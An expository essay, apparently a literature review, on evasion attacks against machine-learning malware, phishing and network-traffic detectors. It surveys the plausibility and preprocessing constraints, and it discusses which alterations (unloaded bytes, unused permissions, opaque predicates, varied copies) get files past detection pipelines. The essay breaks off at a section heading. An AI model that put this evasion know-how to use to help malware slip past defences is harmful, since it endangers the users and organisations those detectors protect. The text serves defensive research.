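# Plausibility and preprocessing robustness of evasive malware and network traffic

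## Evasive files and the checks around a classifier

Antivirus products have long recognised malicious software (malware) by signatures, which are byte patterns that analysts extract from known samples. Signatures are of little use against programs nobody has catalogued, and such programs are the norm. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) cites a study of 100 million machines in which 94% of applications were unique to a single machine. Vendors therefore added classifiers, statistical models fitted to large collections of labelled files, which can score any file, including new ones.

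In an evasion attack on such a classifier, the attacker alters a malicious program, app, document or stream of network traffic so that the classifier labels it benign but it still does its harm. The literature on Windows programs alone contains several dozen such attacks. Most researchers tested them on a classifier alone. In a product, other software may unpack or clean the file before the classifier scores it, separate checks look for other signs of malice, and a person occasionally opens the file. An altered object, or artifact, that evades the classifier may not get through these other steps.

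### One program, stage by stage

Vendors publish little about how their malware detectors work. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, pieced together the usual design from company documents and built an open imitation, OBELISK. Suppose a Windows program reaches such a system as an email attachment. The program is a PE (Portable Executable) file, which contains headers that Windows uses to load it, sections that hold code and data, and sometimes trailing bytes that Windows never loads.

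OBELISK first checks a file against the hashes (short fingerprints) of 2,648 Windows system files, which it passes as benign, and 236 malware signatures. If the file matches either list, OBELISK classifies it within hundredths of a second, without further checks.

A file that matches nothing goes on to parsing, where software identifies its headers, code and other parts. Parsing can fail, since malware often breaks the rules of the format, and whoever runs the system must decide in advance how to treat those failures. Labelling every unreadable file malicious causes more false alarms, but labelling them all benign gives attackers a way to avoid detection. Ponte and colleagues left such files out of their tests, which is reasonable when comparing designs, but a working product has to handle them.

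Defenders who clean or unpack files do so before the classifier scores them. Packing means compressing or encrypting a program so that its real code appears only when it runs. Ordinary developers also pack their software, to shrink it or to hinder copying, so packing doesn't prove that a file is malicious. Automatic unpacking usually requires running the program at least partly in an emulator, which takes time. Raff and Nicholas point out that obfuscation can itself be a sign of malware, so a defender who removes it before scoring may lose that sign.

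OBELISK then extracts features from the file, converting it into a list of numbers, which takes about a quarter of a second. A classifier turns the numbers into a probability *p* that the file is malicious. The faster versions of OBELISK then apply two thresholds set by a small number δ. They call the file benign if *p* ≤ δ, malicious if *p* ≥ 1 − δ, and send it onward only if *p* lies between. At the largest δ that Ponte and colleagues tried, about 0.037, the system releases a program without further inspection when the model assigns it a 3% chance of being malware.

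Files with uncertain classifications go to an emulator, which runs the program in a simulated Windows and records what it does, and another model scores that record. Emulation takes about eight seconds per file and often fails. Ponte and colleagues obtained successful reports for 78,084 of 100,212 training files. Real systems may also consider where a file came from, including the reputation of the download site or of the machines that already hold a copy. Changing a program's bytes does not change the reputation of the site that serves it.

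Human analysts are the last check, and they can examine only a small share of files by hand because each one takes so long. Raff and Nicholas report that an expert often needs about ten hours to characterise one malicious program, and that analysts in a later survey gave times ranging from hours to weeks.

### Reading a program and running it

Everything up to the emulator is static analysis, which examines the file without executing it. It is quick and safe, but it can miss code that is packed or generated only at run time. Dynamic analysis runs the program in a controlled environment and monitors which files it opens, which system functions it calls and which hosts it contacts over the network.

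A program's behaviour is hard to observe reliably, because malware can detect that it is inside a virtual machine and hide its malicious actions, or wait for a particular application that the test machine lacks. Testing every possible path is impractical, since a program with *b* yes-or-no branches may have up to 2ᵇ paths, even without loops. Ponte and colleagues found their behaviour model less accurate than their static one, in line with earlier work. Most evasion research concerns static classifiers, partly because there are hardly any stable public tools for testing behaviour-based ones.

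### The file and its numbers

Researchers distinguish the problem space, which contains the real objects, from the feature space, which contains the numerical vectors that a classifier computes from them. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, write φ for the step from file to vector and *f* for the step from vector to label. An attacker with a malicious file *z* wants a new file *z′* that solves

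minimise cost(*z′*, *z*), subject to *f*(φ(*z′*)) = benign.

Turning a modified feature vector back into an image is comparatively easy because the features are more or less the pixels. For programs, φ usually has no inverse, so an attacker may find a vector that the classifier labels benign but that no working program has. The nearest working program will differ from that vector in ways the attacker did not want. These differences, known as side-effect features, can make the classifier label the program malicious again. Ling and colleagues therefore regard attacks that end with a vector as unrealistic, and require an actual file that keeps the format, still runs and is still malicious.

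Such files exist because a program can contain much that does not affect what it does. Every PE file starts with a small header for MS-DOS, an operating system long out of use. Windows ignores section names. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) explain in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* that most of a file can be rearranged without changing its meaning, because the headers locate the remaining contents by pointers. The code may also include instructions that never run or that leave the result unchanged.

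However, a program can tolerate enormous changes in some places and none in others. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022) warn in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* that one misplaced value can break a whole program. Because an image tolerates a faint change almost anywhere and a program does not, the overall size of the change, the usual measure in image research, is not very meaningful here.

How well attackers can use this freedom depends on what they know. A white-box attacker knows the classifier completely, including its features and fitted parameters, and can calculate which changes lower the score. A black-box attacker can only submit files and read the verdicts, or build a substitute model and hope that files that evade it also evade the real target (a transfer attack). A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, which is realistic for malware detection because many products store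 their signatures, and sometimes a static model, on the customer's computer.

### The classifiers that recur in experiments

MalConv, introduced by Raff, Barker and colleagues, is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes without a parser. It converts each byte into a short learned vector and applies 128 filters to consecutive blocks of 500 bytes. It keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file, and a final layer turns those 128 values into a score. Its designers wanted it to recognize a pattern wherever it appears, because the contents of a PE file are so easy to move around. As a result, it processes bytes that Windows never loads in the same way as code. The version in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) accepts up to 2 megabytes, padding shorter files and truncating longer ones. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) reviews later raw-byte detectors,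 including Transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) provides a dataset of 1.1 million Windows files and a method for describing each file with 2,351 numbers. These cover eight groups of properties: general facts (such as size), header fields, imported functions, exported functions, sections, the frequency of each byte value, the local randomness of the bytes, and statistics on readable text. Anderson and Roth trained a model made of many small decision trees on these features, and "an EMBER model" in the evasion literature generally means a model of this kind. Appending text to a program to shift its text statistics also changes its file size and byte frequencies, which are side-effect features in this case.

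Anderson and Roth trained MalConv on the same files for comparison. With false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of benign files, the EMBER model caught just under 93% of the malware and MalConv caught 92.2%. With false alarms on fewer than 1%, they caught 98.2% and 97.3%. Anderson and Roth called their dataset relatively "easy" because they had kept only malware that more than 40 antivirus vendors already recognised.

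*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) updates the collection with 3.2 million files and 2,568 features. Eighty-eight of the features record parser errors and warnings, because malware packed or modified after compilation often fails to parse correctly. An alteration that confuses the parser can therefore become evidence that the file is malicious.

*DREBIN* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) presents a malware detector designed to run on Android phones. Phones have too little computing power to monitor apps as they execute, so the detector relies on static analysis. It collects an app's components, such as the permissions it uses, suspicious API calls (calls to functions Android offers apps) and network addresses, and feeds them to a linear model, which adds up one weight per component. The detector can therefore show the user which components led to a warning. Arp and colleagues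 reported that it detected 94% of the malware in a large dataset with few false alarms.

### What a VirusTotal count can show

VirusTotal is a website that runs a submitted file through about 70 antivirus products and lists their verdicts. Researchers use it to label training data and to report that altering a file reduced the number of detections.

Researchers have no agreed cut-off for labelling. Anderson and Roth required more than 40 detections, Joyce and colleagues required five from companies with no known ties to each other, and others have used four detections or 30% of the products. *Measuring and modeling the label dynamics of online anti-malware engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 academic papers that rely on the site to examine such practices. In Raff and Nicholas's summary of the result, verdicts fluctuate for months before they settle, harmless packed files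 attract false alarms, and some products appear to change their verdicts to follow others, so the verdicts of seventy products cannot be treated as seventy independent opinions.

The absence of antivirus detections is weak evidence that a file is benign. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 files that no product flagged at first but that enough products flagged at least 30 days later for the files to be labeled malicious. A model trained on EMBER2024 also had trouble with these files. Its area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.997 on the ordinary test set and 0.572 when these files replaced the ordinary malware. Rarity could explain part of the drop, because having few malicious files among 300,000 benign ones lowers this measure for any model. But the model scored 0.899 on an even smaller set of malware from families absent from the training data, so rarity cannot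 explain most of the drop. The data don't show how the 6,315 files escaped detection, and perhaps only a few were altered to evade a machine-learning classifier.

Suppose an experimenter alters a file and the number of scanners flagging it falls from 50 to 30. Twenty scanners changed their verdict that day, but the file would not necessarily have infected any of their customers. According to the trade outlet SecurityWeek, the site's check is static and relies heavily on signature engines, so the count excludes the behavioural part of a product, which would act once the program ran. Joyce and colleagues describe the mix as signatures, heuristics and machine learning. The comparison also needs a control, since a random change of the same size might evade some brittle signatures too.

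### Three different success rates for one attack

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of malicious files that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags. Lowering the detection threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means little unless the false positive rate is reported with it. At a false positive rate of 1%, a company that scans a million benign files gets 10,000 false alarms, and many uses require a rate below 0.1%.

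The attack success rate is roughly the share of altered malicious files that the detector labels benign. Careful experimenters count only files that the detector flagged before the alteration and that still work after it. Ponte and colleagues use a stricter related measure, the transfer rate, which is the share of attacks that defeat both the model they were computed against and the real target.

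Suppose a classifier flags 180 malicious programs. An attacker then alters each one by adding bytes that Windows never loads, so all 180 still run.

| Point of measurement | Altered files still labelled benign | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, on the files as submitted | 144 of 180 | 80% |
| Same classifier, after a tool has stripped the unloaded bytes | 45 of 180 | 25% |
| Whole system, with signatures and a behaviour model added | 18 of 180 | 10% |

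All three percentages are correct, and a paper could report any of them as the attack's success rate. The second might exceed the first if the stripping tool crashed on some of the altered files and the system let unreadable files pass. Ponte and colleagues note that testing a classifier in isolation can mislead in both directions, because earlier stages may weaken an attack before it reaches the model, but an attacker can ignore the failures and distribute only the files that get through every stage. Eighteen working files may be enough for that.

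Researchers disagree about which row of such a table matters. Some consider an evasion a real threat only if the artifact would look ordinary to a person (plausibility) and would still evade detection after being cleaned or rewritten (preprocessing robustness). Others argue that an attacker only needs to get past the detector in use, however odd the file looks. Still others would change the detector so that its verdict ignores anything an attacker can freely add.

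## The view that a real attack must pass inspection and survive preprocessing

Research on fooling classifiers grew quickly in the 2010s, but little of it dealt with working malicious files. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) reported more than 1,600 papers in six years, of which roughly 40 were about malware, and many of those 40 worked only in the feature space. Their paper, published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2020, makes the main case for requiring that an attack be plausible and survive preprocessing, as well as be classified as benign.

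Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone designing an attack to state four constraints in advance. Two keep the file valid and working by specifying which transformations are available to the attacker (adding code but never removing it, for example) and which behaviour must stay the same. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so they settle for automated tests on which the original and altered programs must give the same results. Most of the disagreement is about the other two constraints, plausibility and robustness to preprocessing.

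### The two constraints

Let *z* be the original malicious object and *T* the sequence of transformations that turns it into the artifact *T*(*z*). Plausibility depends on a set Π of tests, which people usually carry out by hand. Each test π returns 1 if the object looks like a genuine member of its kind and 0 otherwise. The artifact is plausible if and only if π(*T*(*z*)) = 1 for every π in Π.

Researchers have mostly checked plausibility by asking experts. Pierazzi and colleagues mention studies of altered source code, which should look as if a programmer wrote it, and of patterned eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition but should still look like something a person might wear. They also allow for attacks that are plausible by construction. An attacker who inserts code from real software has some reason to expect it to look real, though no analyst has checked it.

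Preprocessing here means any automatic step without machine learning that alters the object before the classifier sees it. Let Λ be the set of steps that the attacker should expect. An artifact is robust to preprocessing if

*A*(*T*(*z*)) = *T*(*z*) for every *A* in Λ.

Examples of such steps are compression for images and the removal of dead code (code that never runs or has no effect) for programs.

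Each definition depends on a list that the experimenter chooses. An experimenter could put only one lenient test in Π, or leave out of Λ the one step that would undo the attack, and then truthfully report that the artifact met both constraints. "Plausible" and "robust" therefore mean little in a paper that doesn't give the lists. Pierazzi and colleagues fault an earlier Android attack by Yang and colleagues partly for not specifying which preprocessing it is supposed to withstand.

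The attacker's whole problem is then to choose *T* from the available transformations so as to

minimise *m*(φ(*T*(*z*))), subject to the behaviour tests, the plausibility tests and the preprocessing condition.

Here φ turns a file into a feature vector, as before, and *m* is the classifier's score for "malicious" minus its score for "benign", so a negative value means that the file evades detection. Ling and colleagues' version of the problem minimised the change to the file, whereas this one puts no general limit on its size. Grosse and colleagues capped the number of features their Android attack could change, but Pierazzi and colleagues argue that such a cap matters less for real objects. That seems right for programs, because an attacker has little reason to care how many features have changed if the altered app works and nobody finds it odd.

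### What the constraints cost the attacker

Suppose the original program has the feature vector *x*, and the attacker has calculated a change δ that would make the classifier label it benign. When the attacker edits the program to make this change, its new feature vector is usually *x* + δ + ε, where ε represents the side-effect features.

Pierazzi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds one API call because the classifier associates it with benign programs. A valid call needs parameters and may need other code that the program lacked, all of which can change other features. Merging two pieces of software also requires resolving duplicate names and declaring classes. The attacker generally cannot compute the side effects ε in advance, and the same code can produce different side effects in two different programs.

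Suppose, for example, that *m* is +2 for the original program and the calculated change would lower it by 3, to −1. If the side effects add 1.4, the real file ends at +0.4 and the classifier still flags it. Side effects can move *m* in either direction, so they could instead subtract 0.5 and make the evasion more secure. But if the attacker starts from the most benign-looking vector that the feature-level rules permit, side effects cannot lower *m* below the calculated score.

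Stricter constraints tend to make side effects larger. An attacker may be able to use an isolated call that does nothing if nobody removes dead code. But if a cleaning step would delete that call, the attacker has to place it in code that appears to have a purpose, and such code has features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues compare this to projection in numerical optimisation, where a solver finds an ideal point outside the permitted region and has to move it back inside. For programs, the permitted region may consist of separate patches with no formula for their borders, so the attacker has to try transformations to find a way back.

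Pierazzi and colleagues also prove two results about when an attack exists. First, a file can evade the classifier only if the feature-level rules permit a vector that evades it. A defender who could show that no permitted vector gets a benign label would also have shown that no real file can evade the classifier, provided the rules allow every change an attacker could make to a real file. Second, they can guarantee that an evasive vector has a matching evasive file only if the attacker can produce every permitted vector exactly, using transformations that satisfy all the constraints. With programs, attackers can rarely do this for all features, but they may manage it for some and can restrict the search to those.

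### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for this view starts with the claim that defenders first remove content that is easy to add and irrelevant to what the file does. Pierazzi and colleagues say that brittle features are usually the first to change when somebody improves a model. They present this as a general observation, without data on what vendors have changed or how quickly. Some of their examples support it better than others.

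Grosse and colleagues' attack adds entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. These entries don't change the app's behaviour, but a defender can check which declared permissions the app's code uses and disregard the rest. A defender could do this early and with little effort, because it requires no knowledge of the attack and no guess about the author's intentions.

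In a study of malicious PDFs by Xu and colleagues, the classifier relied on whether a document contained font objects. A PDF needs fonts to display text, and a malicious one may have no text to display, so fonts could well separate the two classes in a training set. But fonts have nothing to do with whether a document attacks its reader, and anyone can add one. The defender can counter this by dropping the feature, without cleaning the file.

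No-op calls, which have no effect on the program's result, are a harder case. Rosenberg and colleagues' attack relies on them, and Pierazzi and colleagues object that dynamic analysis could remove them. But emulation is slow and often fails, so adding such a call is far easier for the attacker than finding it is for the defender. Pierazzi and colleagues also object that the attack's transformation leaves other traces, which simple checks without machine learning can easily detect. This second objection is more damaging to this particular attack.

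The next premise is that an attack that depends on removable content stops working at the next update. A simple change by the vendor then forces the attacker to find a new method. Once a vendor ignores unused permissions, for example, it can detect every artifact that relies on them, including ones the attacker has not made yet. The vendor has no such simple fix when the added code looks like a working part of the app. The premise is weaker on timing, because an update may take months to arrive and an attacker may need only a few days. This is one reason other researchers treat these constraints as optional.

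If both premises hold, success rates from such attacks seem to overstate the threat, although Pierazzi and colleagues say only that the attacks are weaker. Whether the rates are too high depends on the period they are meant to describe. If an attack gets 80% of malicious apps past a vendor's current classifier, 80% is the correct figure for today and is misleading only as a forecast.

The inference is stronger when the aim is to compare attacks or test defences. One attack might succeed 95% of the time by adding unused permissions, while another succeeds 60% of the time by adding code that no available tool can distinguish from the app's own. The first looks more dangerous if the attacks are ranked by success rate. A vendor who tests a new defence only against the first attack may find that it stops nearly every attempt and conclude that the classifier is now hard to evade, even though the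 defence does nothing to stop the second.

Pierazzi and colleagues take evasion seriously despite the weakness of earlier attacks. They describe existing methods of producing evasive malware as among the least robust of the attacks they compared, but they also report an Android attack, designed to meet all four constraints, that evades the DREBIN classifier. Whether this attack fully meets the preprocessing constraint depends on how well defenders can recognise opaque predicates, the always-true or always-false conditions that keep its added code from running.

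### An unchanged file and a surviving evasion

The condition *A*(*T*(*z*)) = *T*(*z*) requires cleaning to leave the artifact unchanged, which is stricter than the name "robustness to preprocessing" suggests. An attacker only needs the classifier to still label the artifact benign after cleaning. Pierazzi and colleagues do not separate these two conditions, and the following example is not theirs.

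Suppose a normalizer *R*, a tool that rewrites files into a standard form, renames the sections of every Windows program to s1, s2, s3 and so on, and changes nothing else. Windows ignores section names, so the programs still run. Suppose also that a classifier's only features are the functions a program imports, and that an artifact *T*(*z*) evades it because of extra imports. *R* renames the artifact's sections, so *R*(*T*(*z*)) ≠ *T*(*z*) and the artifact fails the test. But *R* doesn't change the artifact's imports, so its feature vector stays the same and the classifier still labels it benign.

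A second artifact might use section names common in benign software to evade a different classifier that does look at those names. *R* erases the names, so this evasion stops working. Both artifacts fail the equality test, although preprocessing defeats only the second. The original malware also fails the test, as does any harmless program whose section names *R* changes. Image compression, one of the authors' examples of preprocessing, raises the same difficulty, because lossy compression changes at least a few pixels in almost any photograph, altered or not.

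There are really three conditions here, and they differ in strength.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *A*(*T*(*z*)) = *T*(*z*) | Cleaning leaves the artifact exactly as it was |
| φ(*A*(*T*(*z*))) = φ(*T*(*z*)) | Cleaning changes nothing that the classifier measures |
| *f*(φ(*A*(*T*(*z*)))) = benign | The classifier labels the cleaned artifact benign |

If an artifact evades the classifier as submitted, each condition in the table implies the one below it, but the reverse does not hold. The artifact with extra imports meets the second and third conditions but not the first. An artifact that loses half of its added content in cleaning but still evades the classifier meets only the third.

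The choice can change the reported result. In the earlier example of 180 altered programs, 45 still evaded the classifier after a tool stripped the unloaded bytes. If the tool removed at least one byte from each file, an experimenter who applied the equality would report that none of the 180 was robust to preprocessing, while one who ran the classifier on the cleaned files would report that 45 were.

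The equality is useful because an experimenter can check it without access to any classifier, and an artifact that passes will evade the same classifiers after cleaning as before. It also suits steps that only delete things. If a tool that removes dead code finds nothing to remove, the attack cannot have depended on dead code that the tool recognises. The equality causes problems for steps that rewrite every file they receive, as normalizers do.

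For those steps, defenders can more usefully check whether *A*(*T*(*z*)) = *A*(*z*). If the cleaned altered artifact is identical to the cleaned original, the classifier must give both the same label. This happens with the section-name attack but not with the attack that adds imports, because *R* never touches imports. In many real cases, cleaning will probably remove only part of an alteration, and defenders must then test the cleaned files to find out whether the evasion survives.

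### The constraint's new name

The journal version, by Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, lists "absent artifacts" in place of the conference paper's robustness to preprocessing and keeps the names of the other three constraints. "Artifacts" here means the traces an alteration leaves, not the altered file itself.

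A preprint version of Pierazzi and colleagues' paper uses the same phrase but defines Λ as a set of leftovers that the altered object must not contain, rather than a set of preprocessing steps. Examples are dead or redundant code, undeclared variables and missing references in programs, and filterable pixel patterns in images. The preprint also redefines *A* as an operator that removes those leftovers, and the object is free of them if applying *A* changes nothing.

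The equation is almost the same, but it fits this idea much better, because an operator that removes leftovers should leave an object unchanged when it finds none. The preprint also suggests counting only leftovers that the attacker's transformations may have introduced, not those already in the original. On that reading, the section-renaming example is no longer a problem, since an ordinary section name is not a leftover.

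The idea is broader in one respect, because a leftover that no cleaning step would delete may still count against the object by revealing that something is wrong with it. An undeclared variable, for example, is a sign of clumsy editing whether or not a tool removes it. This brings the constraint closer to stealth, which concerns automated checks other than the target classifier.

It is also narrower, since an object can be free of leftovers and still stop evading the classifier when a tool rewrites it. For example, an attacker might give a program's sections ordinary names because the classifier associates them with benign software. There may be nothing to remove, yet the normalizer *R* would still undo the attack. An evaluator who finds no leftovers therefore still has to run the classifier on the preprocessed file.

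Cortellazzi and colleagues changed the dataset as well as the name. They use 150,000 Android apps from 2016 and 2018, where the conference paper used 170,000 from 2017 and 2018. They also examine whether adversarial training, in which the defender trains the classifier on evasive examples, makes it more robust. They repeat the earlier paper's warning that "adversarial-malware as a service" is a realistic threat, since each evasive app takes only a few minutes on average to generate.

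## The view that getting past the detector is enough

If an altered app passes the detector and still does its harm, the attacker would seem to have succeeded, however odd the app looks inside. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) defend this view against Pierazzi and colleagues in *DroidBreaker*, a paper on evading Android malware detectors. They require that the changes be feasible in a real app and that the app still behave maliciously, but they argue that the other two of Pierazzi and colleagues' four constraints, robustness to preprocessing and plausibility, should be optional. They are stricter about behaviour than most earlier researchers, who checked little more than whether an altered app installs and starts.

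### Whether anyone does the cleaning

Scano and colleagues say that no machine-learning malware detector to date includes the "trivial" preprocessing steps that critics often cite when dismissing an attack. If this is right, an evaluator who discounts every alteration that such a step could remove is assuming a defence that nobody has deployed, and will overstate how safe a real detector is.

The two detectors cited for this claim are DREBIN and MaMaDroid, a 2017 system that models sequences of API calls. Both come from academic papers, and neither is recent. The claim may well be fair to the research literature, but we can't infer from two published detectors what commercial products do, and vendors have good reason not to tell attackers what their products strip out. *DroidBreaker* gives at best indirect evidence about commercial products. Its altered apps drew about half as many detections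 on VirusTotal as the originals, so any cleaning those scanners do did not prevent the drop. The scanners that still flagged the apps may have cleaned them first, or may have matched a signature that the alteration left unchanged, and we can't distinguish these cases from the number of detections.

Scano and colleagues also doubt that the cleaning is as easy as its advocates suppose. To delete unreachable code, a tool has to work out which code can run. Android apps contain many callbacks, functions that Android itself calls when the user taps a button or a message arrives, so the app's own code may never call them. Apps can also use reflection to call a function by a name that the program may build only at run time. Deleting all code without a visible caller will therefore remove working parts of legitimate apps, but a tool that keeps any code it can't rule out will also keep the attacker's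 additions.

This difficulty depends on the alteration. Unused permissions are much easier to find than a branch that can never run. The cleaned copy also doesn't have to work as an app, since the defender only needs features from it and can train the classifier on copies cleaned in the same way. Mistaken deletions would then reduce accuracy somewhat but wouldn't break the apps on users' phones. The worse risk is that, before classification, the tool deletes the code that would show an app is malicious.

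Scano and colleagues call the preprocessing requirement "poorly specified". This is a stronger objection, because Pierazzi and colleagues let each experimenter choose the preprocessing steps. But an experimenter can keep the requirement and make it specific by naming the tools and running them.

They also concede that they could use techniques from earlier work to make their changes harder to remove. This would probably add more side-effect features, so a success rate measured on removable additions may not hold for ones that are harder to remove.

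### Whether anyone looks

Pierazzi and colleagues treated transplanted code and opaque predicates as plausible by construction, but not obfuscation. Scano and colleagues object that an opaque predicate is itself a kind of obfuscation, and that no study has tested such plausibility claims by asking analysts whether the resulting apps look ordinary. Both objections seem right, and they are a good reason to distrust a paper's claim that its artifacts are plausible. But they don't show that an attacker can do without plausibility, which Scano and colleagues defend with an older argument about images.

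Much of the research on defending image classifiers had assumed that an attacker must make changes no person could detect. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service where this constraint applies and found no compelling case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it.

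Scano and colleagues quote this finding loosely, as a statement about "imperceptibility". Gilmer and colleagues were asking whether a person could tell the altered object from its original, whereas plausibility only requires the app to look like some ordinary app. Gilmer and colleagues treat this weaker requirement separately, under the name "non-suspicious input", and describe situations that call for it. For example, someone banned from a building with face-recognition cameras needs a disguise that the guards will also accept, but if there are no guards, any disguise that fools the cameras is enough.

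They put malware in another category, where the attacker can submit anything that delivers its payload and "human perception may not play a role". They also find it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves to small changes to a given file. These remarks about malware, rather than the sentence about images, support Scano and colleagues, although "may" leaves open the possibility that a human analyst's perception matters.

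Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, give the simpler reason that the target of malware doesn't look at its bytes. They contrast this with a fraudulent email that carries a bank's logo. The sender can distort the logo only slightly to get it past a spam filter, because the customer still has to take it for the real one. Malware can grow by any amount and infect its victim just as well.

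This is convincing about victims, but Pierazzi and colleagues were mostly concerned with analysts, who do look. Automated checks can also detect tampering, and Gimenez and colleagues' own features include signs of it, such as changes to the MS-DOS leftovers at the start of a Windows file. Sometimes a person looks later and reverses the result. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a cheque altered so that a machine reads a larger sum. A bank teller who compares the image of the cheque with the transaction will notice the mismatch, and the bank can take the money back. A company can't reverse the theft in the same way once malware has copied its files.

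### What attackers are known to do

Evidence about real attacks favours the view that crude methods are often enough, although most of it concerns phishing, where criminals imitate a company's website to steal passwords. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) brought together academics and industry researchers, including Pierazzi, so the two views do not belong to separate camps. Many published attacks rely on gradients, which show how a classifier's score responds to small changes in the input. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence that any real incident involved computing gradients.

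Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples, which human experts had to sort. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found tricks that have been known for decades and still work.

These pages are not an ideal sample, however. The detector gave uncertain results for them and passed them to a person, so they had not fully got past it, and the sample excludes any page that the detector confidently classified as harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues also attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted, so many of these pages may not have been attempts at evasion.

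Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, used a much larger set of about 451,000 real phishing sites, reported between July 2021 and July 2023. They tested seven detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of known brands, and examined 6,000 failures by hand. One page had the Facebook name in capitals and a different font. Others had a recoloured logo or none, and without a logo, a detector that relies on logos can do little to identify the brand. Some pages lacked the login form that a detector's earlier stages look for.

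Phishing victims look at the page, so they can see these changes, but a visible change need not look suspicious. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) found in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* that people notice added typos far more than a replaced background. Intent is also hard to judge from a page, since a missing logo could be a deliberate trick or careless copying.

For network traffic, the case rests more on argument than on data. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see the parameters of a deployed intrusion detector, and that its operators don't offer outsiders a way to query it. It therefore regards simple changes made without knowledge of the model as the most practical attacks. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence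 Security*, surveyed practitioners and likewise found that researchers often assume more access than attackers usually have.

None of this quite settles the dispute over plausibility and preprocessing, because an attacker can ignore gradients and still care how a file looks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real adversary might try random changes and keep the best ones, which could produce a file just as strange as one made with gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues also admit that they cannot prove the claim in their title. They call for forensic research on the question, since an attacker who did compute gradients might leave no sign of it.

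The paper's more useful lesson may be about what "the detector" means. One of its case studies is Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block attacks at scale, few events reach the deep-learning model at the end, and an attacker has to get past every layer. The view that getting past the detector is enough is much easier to defend if "the detector" means this whole system. Under that definition, though, preprocessing matters wherever the system includes it, and plausibility matters wherever the system sends doubtful files to a person.

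### What the attacker wants

Fooling a model is rarely the attacker's aim. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world attacks on machine learning, mostly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS. It warns that some of these attacks would not achieve what a real attacker wants, and that academics carried out others without malice. The purpose of the evasion determines whether an attacker needs artifacts that are plausible or that survive preprocessing.

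An attacker who wants only one infection does not need plausibility or preprocessing robustness in general. The malware has to survive only the preprocessing that the target uses at the time of the attack, and it has to convince an analyst only if one sees it before it runs. If it copies a company's files within an hour, it matters little if an expert finds the program implausible a week later. However, the attacker may not know which preprocessing steps the target uses and may get only one try, so some robustness to common steps is still a sensible precaution.

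An attacker who wants to stay inside a network for months needs to do much more than get past the detector once. Scanners will examine the file again after each update, possibly with new preprocessing steps, and an investigator may open it after noticing something else on the machine. Pierazzi and colleagues' constraints are nearly necessary in this case. Even Gilmer and colleagues, who reject undetectable changes as a requirement, allow that a less noticeable attack may stay usable for longer. Alternatively, the attacker can keep replacing the file before anyone detects it.

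How well replacement works depends on how easily the attacker can make a new alteration. Suppose a crude alteration gets 80% of malicious files past a product but stops working after two days, when the vendor updates it. A more careful alteration gets only 40% past but lasts thirty days. An attacker with a single target does better with the crude one. If the attacker sends out 100 files a day, the crude alteration gets 160 through in total and the careful one gets 1,200. But an attacker who can make a new crude alteration every two days gets 2,400 through in thirty days, and so doesn't need the careful one.

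Nobody seems to know what a new alteration costs. Of the 88 papers Apruzzese and colleagues found on attacking or defending machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money. Researchers usually count queries to the detector instead, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first.

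Attacks distributed in bulk must also vary from copy to copy, a requirement that neither constraint covers. Once a vendor obtains one copy, anything that all the copies share can become a signature. A block of code from a real app may look ordinary in one file and still identify ten thousand files that contain it. A practitioner quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues says the main expense is building a tool that makes "a diverse set of attacks with no obvious watermarks". Real phishing kits already vary their output. Push Security's *Page obfuscation* describes one that gives its page a random title each time it loads.

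Preprocessing can hurt a mass distributor of malware even if it never changes the classifier's verdict. Let *T*₁(*z*) and *T*₂(*z*) be two differently altered copies of malware *z*, and let *A* be a cleaning step. If *A*(*T*₁(*z*)) = *A*(*T*₂(*z*)), a vendor who has caught one copy can recognise the other by its hash after cleaning, even though both still evade the classifier. An attacker with one target and one file does not have this problem.

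## The view that detectors should ignore what an attacker can freely add

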